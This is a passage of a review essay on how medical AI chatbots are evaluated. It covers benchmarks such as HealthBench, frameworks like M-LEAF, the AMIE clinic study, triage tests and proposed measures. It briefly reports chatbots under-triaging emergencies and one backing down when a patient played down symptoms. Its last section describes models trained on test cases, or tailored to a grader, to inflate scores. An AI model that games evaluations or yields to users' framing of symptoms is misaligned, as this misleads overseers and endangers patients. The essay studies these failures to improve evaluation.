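As an alternative, Abbasian and colleagues offered a table that defines each metric and, in nearly every case, lists existing tests for it. Many of these tests have little to do with the metric. Those for emotional support include IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and those for interpretability include school mathematics problems and programming exercises. The framework therefore includes emotional support as a metric but has no usable way to measure it. Abbasian and colleagues warn that existing tests may not suit a particular kind of user, medical field or task.

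The performance metrics, by contrast, are easy to define, but those such as memory use and the number of calculations per reply describe only the computer's work. A model's parameter count would not have predicted the delays at Penda when many clinicians used AI Consult at once.

QUEST has 17 dimensions. It suggests a rating scale for 15 of them, and for nine of those it suggests no other method. Its example questions make some dimensions quite precise. For consistency, evaluators compare repeated answers and choose one of four grades, ranging from differences in wording to incompatible answers. For harm, they decide whether an answer contains potentially harmful information. "Usefulness" covers whether advice applies to the user's context, but QUEST does not specify which facts about a clinic an evaluator should check.

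The review behind QUEST also shows that such ratings usually rest on little evidence. In an earlier preprint, Tam and colleagues report that the median study of clinical decision support had two evaluators and 22 outputs. If a tool gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of its replies, as the first version of AI Consult did, a study of 22 replies would have about a one in six chance of finding none (0.922²² ≈ 0.17). Only 41 of the 142 studies reviewed stated that evaluators did not know who or what had written the answers, and 80 gave no information on this.

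By 2024 there were too many frameworks. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Healthcare AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (Hua, Xia and colleagues, 2024) collected 356 questions from 11 of them and reduced these to 271, arranged as a pyramid. Safety, privacy and fairness form the base (56 questions), trustworthiness and usefulness the middle (107), and design and operation the top (108). An evaluator starts at the base and can stop if the chatbot fails there. Most of the 11 frameworks had concentrated on top-level topics such as user experience, but the patients, clinicians and others whom the team consulted cared more about safety and usefulness.

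Hua and colleagues describe the pyramid as a scaffold for an evaluation, not an evaluation in itself. They deliberately gave no scores because users weigh the same facts differently. One patient may accept that a company keeps her conversations for training, and another may refuse to use the chatbot because of it. Leaving out scores is sensible for someone choosing a chatbot, but evaluators cannot use 271 unscored questions to show whether this year's version is safer than last year's.

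### How HealthBench scores a conversation

HealthBench defines its measure in much more detail. Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria and giving each one positive or negative points. The chatbot being tested writes the next reply, and another language model checks it against every criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

In an invented example, a mother writes at night that her four-year-old has a fever and a stiff neck, and asks what to give him.

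| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take him to emergency care now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about a rash or drowsiness | +4 | No | Yes |
| Gives a safe dose of a fever medicine | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain words | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that he can wait until morning | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 16/20 = 80% | 2/20 = 10% |

Without the negative criterion, Reply B would score 50%, a poor reflection of how dangerous it is.

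The original HealthBench test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, from 262 physicians across 60 countries. A language model wrote most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes two subsets. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and applies 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviour such as emergency referral. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which leading models scored below 32%.

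*HealthBench Professional*, a version for clinicians, followed in April 2026. Physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health workers, and three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The conversations cover advice about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Because a long reply can meet more criteria by including everything, a reply loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

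The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and replies written by physicians scored 43.7. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the physicians answered questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures are useful mainly for understanding the test.

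OpenAI chose conversations that its own models found difficult, so a score of 48.1 does not mean that GPT-5.4 gets half of clinicians' questions wrong. That choice should have lowered OpenAI's scores, which makes GPT-5.4's lead over physicians more convincing. Other features of the test favour OpenAI. For example, GPT-5.4 did the grading, and a model may score its own style higher, although specific criteria leave less room for this. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is smaller than the penalty for 500 extra characters, so small differences mean little.

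In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users in June 2026, above those written by other physicians. The model also failed less often to adapt its replies to local healthcare or to mention warning signs. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not give the share itself, so the drop could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

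This is good evidence that current models write better replies than physicians when both have only a text message to work from. It is not evidence about the later links, because the users in HealthBench exist only as text and never act. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers approved of most of AI Consult's red-alert advice but only a minority of clinicians' responses to it. A rubric could have measured the quality of the advice, but not how clinicians responded.

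HealthBench also tests a single reply to a prewritten conversation. The Kenyan diabetes chatbot that backed down when a pregnant woman played down her symptoms might have passed such a test on its first reply. HealthBench covers setting fit better than the other frameworks because one of its seven themes tests whether a reply adapts to regional diseases and available resources. But a rubric can only account for shortages that are evident from the conversation, and a clinician may not know that the pharmacy ran out of a drug that morning.

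### M-LEAF's measures and its failure rule

M-LEAF comes closest to defining a measure for every dimension it lists. Each of its 22 dimensions has a description, a test procedure and a metric. For example, to test how well a chatbot takes a patient's history, an evaluator plays a patient who begins with a complaint such as "my head hurts" and reveals the other facts on a checklist only if the chatbot asks about them. Another metric is the share of citations that support the claims they are cited for, which would have exposed the invented references that doctors in the Soroka study rated generously.

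Smodiš and colleagues convert every result to a score from 0 to 5 and consider a system inadequate for clinical use if any score is below 1, whatever its other scores. This rule is sound because an average can hide a dangerous fault, but the conversion makes it too lenient. An error rate between 10% and 20% scores 1, so the rule would not exclude a chatbot that gave unsafe advice in 15% of cases.

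An M-LEAF score can also depend on whether an evaluator uses the success rate or the error rate. A chatbot that recognises 79% of emergencies scores 4 on its success rate, but its 21% error rate is above the 20% threshold and scores 0, a critical failure. M-LEAF uses the success rate as its main metric and reports missed emergencies separately, so this chatbot could appear close to excellent.

Clinicians use the system in only one part of M-LEAF. They carry out simulated tasks and then complete the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding the work felt. This measures workload, which is one part of usability, but not whether the clinicians followed the system's advice or whether they should have.

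The framework has had only small trials. In one, final-year medical students scored the replies of GPT-4o and HomeDOCtor, a Slovenian assistant built on GPT-4o, to 100 written cases. Their scores for the two did not differ significantly. Only one student rated each reply, so the trial could not measure agreement between raters. A second trial covered the whole framework with one example per dimension, so the error rate for each dimension could only be 0% or 100%. Smodiš and colleagues call both trials preliminary. One of them, Matjaž Gams, also worked on HomeDOCtor.

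### A service-quality index without accuracy

Gu and Wang asked 20 Chinese experts to rate possible indicators in two rounds, then to compare them in pairs to set their weights. The resulting framework has five dimensions and 17 indicators. The dimensions are weighted 0.239 for assurance (relevant, understandable replies), 0.237 for reliability, 0.187 for human-likeness, 0.170 for tangibility (the software and its layout) and 0.167 for responsiveness.

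The index omits diagnostic accuracy because patients generally lack the knowledge to judge it. That is a sound reason for a patient questionnaire, and it fits the finding that lay people rate inaccurate answers almost as highly as accurate ones. But it means the index measures service, not clinical quality. Its "trustworthy advice" criterion requires detailed explanations and consistent advice, so a chatbot that explained its answers in detail but always misdiagnosed malaria as a cold could score well.

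Some weights are hard to defend in medicine. A kind name, image and voice count for 0.060, more than protecting privacy (0.051) or stating the limits of an answer (0.050). These differences may not reflect a consensus, since the experts' agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Gu and Wang wanted to represent the patient's perspective, but the experts came from hospital quality departments, universities and health commissions. No patient has yet used the index. The index gives each indicator a one-sentence definition and a weight, but doesn't explain how to score it.

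### What reporting guidelines add

Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose about a study so that readers can judge it, but researchers choose the measures themselves. Many journals expect authors to follow these guidelines.

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Authors must report which version of the system they used, how they handled poor or missing input data, what expertise users needed and how the output contributed to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none. The version matters especially for language models, because a trial of one release is weak evidence about how the next will perform.

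DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in which clinicians first use a decision-support system with real patients. Authors report errors, harms, usability, how users' performance changed with practice, and any changes to the system during the study. They also report how far users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds. These last items address appropriate reliance, which the five frameworks in the table miss, but DECIDE-AI does not specify how to calculate it. One team could measure only overall agreement while another separated the errors that advice corrected from those it introduced, and both would comply.

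Tam and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that CONSORT-AI and similar guidelines did not cover human evaluation of language models. CHART (2025), a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, filled part of the gap. It has 12 items and requires authors to identify the exact model, give their prompts, describe when and how they questioned the chatbot, and explain how they defined a good answer. It does not require studies to include patients or clinicians as users.

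### What regulators ask for

Regulators could require evidence on the later links, but they require only some of it. They revise their guidance often, though the underlying laws change more slowly.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and let them review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely mainly on the software. This safeguard depends on clinicians doing the review, and the experiment in Pakistan, in which planted errors misled even doctors trained in AI, gives reason to doubt that they will. Many products that do count as devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial.

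The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires a clinical evaluation of every device. It defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, shown by measurable outcomes that matter to patients, or a positive effect on patient management or public health. A manufacturer can therefore argue for clinical benefit based on better decisions about care as well as better health outcomes. Smodiš and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act (2024) adds obligations on transparency, robustness and human oversight. A tool could meet these obligations without providing any clinical benefit.

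The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health products. The framework guides health service buyers and is not a licence to sell. For products that diagnose or guide treatment, NICE asks for evidence of effectiveness that is relevant to British care, and evidence that the benefits appear in practice. The framework comes closer to covering clinical applicability than the American and European rules do because it takes the setting into account.

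### Can one framework serve every tool?

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, argue that a universal standard is unlikely to be adequate. They reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's replies. Of these, 26 concerned clinical uses such as diagnosis and treatment, and 45 concerned public health, which here includes patient information and education.

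Researchers checked agreement with guidelines more often in clinical studies than in public-health studies (27% versus 11%). In public-health studies, they more often checked whether readers could understand the replies (44% versus 27%) and whether the replies might cause harm (22% versus 8%). Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on the purpose, the risk and the user.

The conclusion is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly. With so few studies, none of the three differences is statistically significant. More importantly, the figures reflect what researchers chose to check, which may not be what a tool needs to be checked for. For example, only two of the 26 clinical studies assessed potential harm, but harm clearly matters no less when a doctor is choosing a drug.

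The review gives a better argument for some common definitions. Studies used "usefulness" for qualities that Yang and colleagues classified as relevance, completeness or clarity. Some asked clinicians whether lay people would understand a reply, when they could have asked lay people. A hospital cannot compare two chatbots that do the same job if every study defines its own terms and picks its own judges.

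One framework can serve many tools if it fixes the questions and lets the measures vary. An evaluator can ask whether the user responded well to the advice of either a patient's chatbot or a doctor's AI assistant. The evaluator would find out whether the mother of the child with a stiff neck took him to hospital that night, and would compare a clinician's prescription before and after the advice. A program that only drafts appointment letters needs neither measure, but someone should still check that the letters give the right date.

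## What would a fuller set of measures contain?

No published framework measures every link between a usable tool and a healthier patient, but individual studies have measured nearly all of these links. The table combines their measures into one set, which no professional body or regulator has adopted as a standard.

| Group | Measure | How to compute it | Data needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
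| Usability | Task success | Tasks done without a serious slip ÷ tasks attempted | An observer and about 20 typical users | Whether the advice was right |
| Usability | System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten answers converted to a score from 0 to 100 | A form after use | Mistakes that users did not notice |
| Advice quality | Severe-error rate | Cases with at least one severe error ÷ all cases, with omissions counted separately | Realistic cases, and physicians' ratings of each possible action | What users would do with the advice |
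| Advice quality | Stability | Cases in which the advice stays the same when irrelevant details change ÷ all cases | Several runs of each case in different wording | Whether the stable advice is right |
| Effect on decisions | Appropriate reliance | Right advice followed ÷ chances to follow it, and wrong advice rejected ÷ chances to reject it | First decision, advice, final decision, and an independent judgment of each | Whether patients recovered |
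| Effect on decisions | Net benefit | Correct actions minus unnecessary ones, weighted by a threshold | Decisions with and without the tool, and a threshold chosen beforehand | The quality of a choice among several drugs |
| Harm | Harm uptake | Harmful recommendations that users acted on ÷ harmful recommendations made | Records or telephone calls after each harmful reply | Harm from advice that the tool never gave |
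| Patient outcome | Treatment failure, admission or death | Rate with the tool minus rate without it | Follow-up of two randomised groups | Why the tool helped or failed |
| Time and cost | Minutes and money per visit | Average with the tool, including supervision, minus average without it | Logs, staff hours and bills | Whether the care was worth the money |
| Setting fit | Feasible share | Recommendations the clinic can carry out that day ÷ all recommendations | Current lists of drugs and tests | Whether the feasible advice is right |
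| Differences between patient groups | Gap in any measure above | Result for one group minus result for the others, with a confidence interval | Enough patients in each group, and groups named beforehand | Problems of people who never got to use the tool |
| Change over time | New errors after an update | Cases that change from right to wrong ÷ cases the old version got right | A fixed set of local cases, and monthly results from real use | Faults in kinds of case that the set lacks |

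### Counting what a tool leaves out

Medical chatbots more often leave out something the patient needs than recommend something dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. Three physicians rated each possible action in each case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, a reply that never mentions an antibiotic makes an error of omission, and one that suggests opioids for the pain makes an error of commission.

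Individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An evaluator who only searched the replies for dangerous sentences would have missed most of these errors.

The exact rates are uncertain. The program that graded the replies often counted an action as omitted when the reply only implied it, which inflates the rates, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so, which lowers them. Comparisons between systems are more reliable. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. That baseline suits a clinic with no specialist within reach, but a clinic whose doctors can phone one the same afternoon should compare the tool with phoning the specialist.

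Omissions also complicate the measurement of harm uptake. Clinicians can't act on a recommendation the tool never made, so the evaluator has to check whether they took the omitted step anyway. Wu and colleagues asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six cases each, two with ordinary resources, two with the chatbot GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher with AI, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have outscored both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. This doesn't mean that doctors should accept every suggestion, because the ratings ignored cost, and a plan with twelve extra tests can be hard to carry out.

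### Matching the measures to the task

How much of the set an evaluator needs depends on what happens when the tool is wrong.

| Tool's task | Example | Measures that matter most | Evidence before routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Explains what a cholesterol test is | Advice quality, and whether readers understand it in their own language | Tests of answers, then simulated users |
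| Advice on seeking care | Tells a parent whether to go to hospital tonight | Emergencies missed, needless visits, and what people did next | Supervised use, with follow-up of those advised to stay at home |
| Support for a clinician | Comments on a prescription | Appropriate reliance, harm uptake, time and setting fit | A trial against usual care |
| Acting without a clinician | Changes an insulin dose | All groups, above all harm and patient outcome | A trial, then monitoring by staff who can stop the tool |

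The first two tasks are hard to keep separate in practice because users decide what to ask. Someone with chest pain will eventually consult a chatbot designed to explain cholesterol tests. Evaluators should therefore use a tool's logs to find the riskiest thing people regularly ask it, and classify the tool by that rather than by the description on its website.

Evaluating advice on seeking care takes more than one accuracy figure. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers collected 960 of its replies about how urgently a patient needed care. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It was also much more likely to recommend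 less urgent care when the description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7).

ChatGPT Health also told 64.8% of people who were not in danger to seek immediate care, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). An evaluation needs both this rate and the rate of missed emergencies, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The rates also need clear labels. Epocrates gives 35% and 48% as the error rates for non-urgent cases and emergencies, but these are almost certainly the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, since each matches 100% minus the failure rate.

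The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender. That is reassuring, but a confidence interval is needed to show how large a gap the test could have missed. The test also used written cases, so it could not show whether a wrong answer would lead a real patient to stay at home. Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test another symptom-guidance tool for both kinds of mistake, and they say the tool needs testing with its intended users before broader clinical use.

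### Matching the measures to the stage of work

Researchers can first test a tool's answers alone, then try it with simulated users, let real people use it under supervision, run a trial, and finally monitor it in routine use. Tests of answers can cover advice quality, stability and part of setting fit. With simulated users, researchers can also test the conversation, including whether the tool asks the right questions. *AIPatient Arena* describes an environment for testing models before deployment, where their mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Supervised use gives the first evidence of how real users respond, and only a trial can show the effect on patient outcomes. Routine monitoring is the best way to find rare harms and changes over time.

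Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, has been through the first three stages. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than primary care physicians did, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended the simulation to several visits per patient. AMIE's plans were at least as good as the physicians' in every area.

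### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The next study took place in a clinic, and Google Research calls it its first step beyond synthetic scenarios. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited patients at a large primary care practice in Boston to chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and *The Lancet* published it in October 2026.

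A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and was to stop it if someone seemed in immediate danger, if it badly distressed the patient, if it might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. The physicians never stopped a chat. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those also saw a doctor.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a run of 100 chats would have no stops about 2.5% of the time (0.964¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025). If the same rate applied to the 1,452 urgent visits that the clinic scheduled during the study, about 52 of them would involve a stop.

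Stopping a chat is also a drastic step, so a count of stopped chats misses smaller problems. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint records three chats in which the supervisor spoke to the patient about the content. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. In the first two cases, the supervisor supplied something that AMIE had left out or made unclear. News reports of the *Lancet* version give higher figures. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) counts up to six chats that physicians corrected or added to. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient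 anxious.

The patients were also a selected group. The researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and people without a laptop or desktop computer. About half of the participants were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Even with this screening, it became clear during the chat that two patients wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem instead of the complaint on their record. Such patients would also use a chatbot open to the public, with no supervisor present.

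AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), placing it in the top three in 73 cases and first in 55. Three physicians established the final diagnosis by reading each patient's records eight weeks after the visit, which is a much better check than asking whether the answer looked right. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reviewers mostly had to rely on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions. If the clinician adopted one of them, AMIE would appear to be right. This could explain why AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases, although they may simply have been easier.

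Other physicians then compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with those of the patients' clinicians. They saw no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical records and the AMIE chat, while AMIE had only the chat. Still, this weakness had not shown up in the simulations. The raters were only partly blinded to who had written each plan. They guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right.

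The table shows how much of the fuller set the study covers.

| Group | What the study found | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 100 of 114 patients finished, and most rated the chat favourably | Partly |
| Advice quality | Final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90% of cases | Yes, but with no count of severe omissions |
| Effect on decisions | Doctors said the chat may have changed what they did in 57% of 44 visits | Partly, because nobody recorded a first decision |
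| Harm | No stops, one made-up statement, one chat rated somewhat harmful | Partly, because there was no comparison group |
| Patient outcome | No comparison of patients' recovery | No |
| Time and cost | No comparison of consultation times or total costs | No |
| Setting fit | Less practical plans, and 16 of 60 forms from doctors who had not had a chance to read the chat | Partly |
| Differences between patient groups | About eight Hispanic and five Asian patients, too few to compare | No |
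| Change over time | A change of model after 50 chats, with both halves combined in the main results | No |

Some of the partial results are weaker than they look. Patients rated AMIE after talking with the supervising physician, who had answered their questions and corrected any mistakes, so their ratings partly reflect that physician. Doctors called AMIE helpful in 33 (75%) of the 44 visits for which they had read the chat and returned a form. Those 33 are about a third of all 98 visits.

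Gaps like these are normal in a feasibility study, whose purpose is to find out whether a larger study would be safe to run, but they matter when people draw broader conclusions. Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced it under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That claim rests mainly on interviews, since the study had no visits without AMIE for comparison. The researchers say the evidence does not yet support using AMIE on its own. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, points out that the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor watching.

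The study could have included more of these measures with little extra effort. Each doctor could have written a provisional plan before opening the AMIE transcript and a final plan afterwards, and the clinic could have recorded how long these visits and ordinary ones lasted.

### Two chatbots with the same usability score

An invented example shows how the measures work together. A rural hospital tries two chatbots for its clinicians, each in 1,000 visits, and both score 85 on the SUS. The clinicians record a decision before and after reading the chatbot's advice. With each chatbot, the clinician's first decision is wrong and the advice is right in 100 visits, and the first decision is right and the advice is harmful in 20.

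| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| SUS | 85 | 85 |
| Right advice followed | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Harm uptake | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Feasible share of recommendations | 95% | 75% |

To average these rows, the hospital would have to reverse harm uptake so that a higher number is better. Clinicians rejected 40% of A's harmful advice and 90% of B's. The average is then 75 for both chatbots, although clinicians acted on six times as large a share of A's harmful advice. The hospital had most of A's other recommendations in stock, and this offsets the harmful prescriptions in the average.

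The average also lets better usability offset harm at a rate nobody chose. If A's designers improved its screens and raised its SUS from 85 to 95, but two more of the 20 patients received harmful treatment, the average would not change, because two of 20 is also ten points.

With separate rows, the hospital can also see what to fix. B needs a list of the local drugs and tests, and clinicians may reject half of its correct advice partly because they cannot carry it out. Clinicians accept most of A's advice, good or bad. A better list of drugs would not help them, but information about when to doubt the advice might.

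A gives the hospital 68 fewer wrong decisions (80 − 12) and B gives it 48 fewer (50 − 2), but B is still the better choice if an introduced error does more than three times as much harm as a corrected error prevents. The hospital should set that ratio before it sees the results, along with a limit on harm uptake that no other result can offset.

Buyers who have to rank ten products will still want one number. Combining results is reasonable when they measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues, for example, combine mild, moderate and severe errors, all of which concern harm to the patient, into one score that gives more weight to the severe ones. A buyer could exclude products that exceed its limits on harm, then rank the rest by the measure that matters most in its own clinics. Reporting only the ranking would hide results like the one in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety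 gaps* (Diaz, 2026). Google's health agent did better than the company's general model, Gemini, on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

### Is a fuller set affordable?

The most obvious objection is cost. Trials are expensive, and so is having a physician watch every chat, as in the Boston study, but they are needed mainly when a tool gives advice on seeking care, supports clinicians or acts alone. Other measures take little work. Checking recommendations against a stock list might take an afternoon. Measuring harm uptake requires follow-up only of visits with harmful advice, which would have been 115 of the 1,469 Penda visits reviewed.

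Automated grading has also made the quality of advice easier to measure. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had to give their 12,747 ratings only once, and a program could then apply them to any new system. The team tested 45 language models and four clinical tools this way. The program agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a jury of language models instead of physicians to rate harm.

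A jury of models may miss the same errors as the model it judges. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies corrected one another better than one company's models corrected themselves, so a mixed jury is probably safer. Physicians should still check a sample of the replies it judges, including those it rated harmless.

### Can trials keep up with the models?

The last patient chatted with AMIE in November 2025, and *The Lancet* published the results eleven months later. Even during the study, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to make little difference to quality.

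McKinney and colleagues recommend evaluating a fixed version of a model, which makes the result clear but soon out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an alternative, proposed by Rosenthal and colleagues, in which researchers update the model under the rules of a continuing trial. The two approaches can be combined. A trial could keep one version for three months, change it on a planned date, and keep a randomised comparison group throughout. Each period would then have its own estimate of the effect, but splitting a trial into four equal periods makes each confidence interval about twice as wide as the full trial's. For smaller projects, the framework suggests a shadow mode like Penda's, or a limited launch with stopping criteria set in advance.

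Some findings from a trial also remain useful after the model is replaced. The failure rate under usual care does not depend on the tool, and clinicians who ignore messages on busy mornings will probably still do so after an upgrade. A hospital that has these figures can test a new model faster.

Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks, especially where no specialist advice is otherwise available. A remote clinic could reasonably start with weaker evidence than a teaching hospital, provided it monitors what happens.

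### Finding rare harms

A study of 100 chats will usually miss a dangerous mistake that occurs in one chat in 1,000. Researchers would have to observe about 3,000 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Wu and colleagues warn that expert review of samples cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures.

Evaluators can find more rare failures by choosing which conversations to review. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month and leaves out urgent advice in 50 of them. A physician who reads 200 random conversations will find one such case on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Suppose also that 300 of the conversations were with users who went to an emergency department within a week, and that these include 30 of the 50 omissions. If the physician reads 200 of those 300 instead, she will find about 20 omissions, which she can study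 to learn what goes wrong and why. The random sample is still useful for estimating how often the chatbot leaves out urgent advice, because people who go to an emergency department are not typical users.

Tests of answers can also include a high share of dangerous cases. A team can write 500 cases of possible meningitis or heart attack and measure in a day how often the tool misses them, whereas a clinic might take years to see that many.

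### What if developers learn to pass the test?

Developers improve what buyers measure, sometimes without improving care. The crudest way to do this is to train a model on the test questions. Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private and checked whether this would expose such cheating. They trained one model on the public cases and let another consult them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main test showed that pattern.

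Even when test cases are private, a developer can tailor a chatbot's replies to the grader. If omissions lower the score, the chatbot can list every test and warning that might apply. In Wu and colleagues' study, instructions that encouraged complete answers raised the scores of general models. A clinician with thirty people waiting may find a long list less useful than a short reply that gives the two most urgent actions.

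Evaluators can best guard against misleading scores by reporting measures in pairs, so that the easy way to improve one makes the other worse. They should report omissions alongside unnecessary recommendations, missed emergencies alongside needless hospital visits, and how often users follow correct advice alongside how often they reject wrong advice. They should also measure how long users take to read the replies.

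Patient outcomes are harder to manipulate, but a developer can still influence them by choosing the patients. A trial that enrols only young adults with minor complaints will record few failures even if the tool works poorly. Independent researchers should therefore choose the participants and report how many people they turned away and why.
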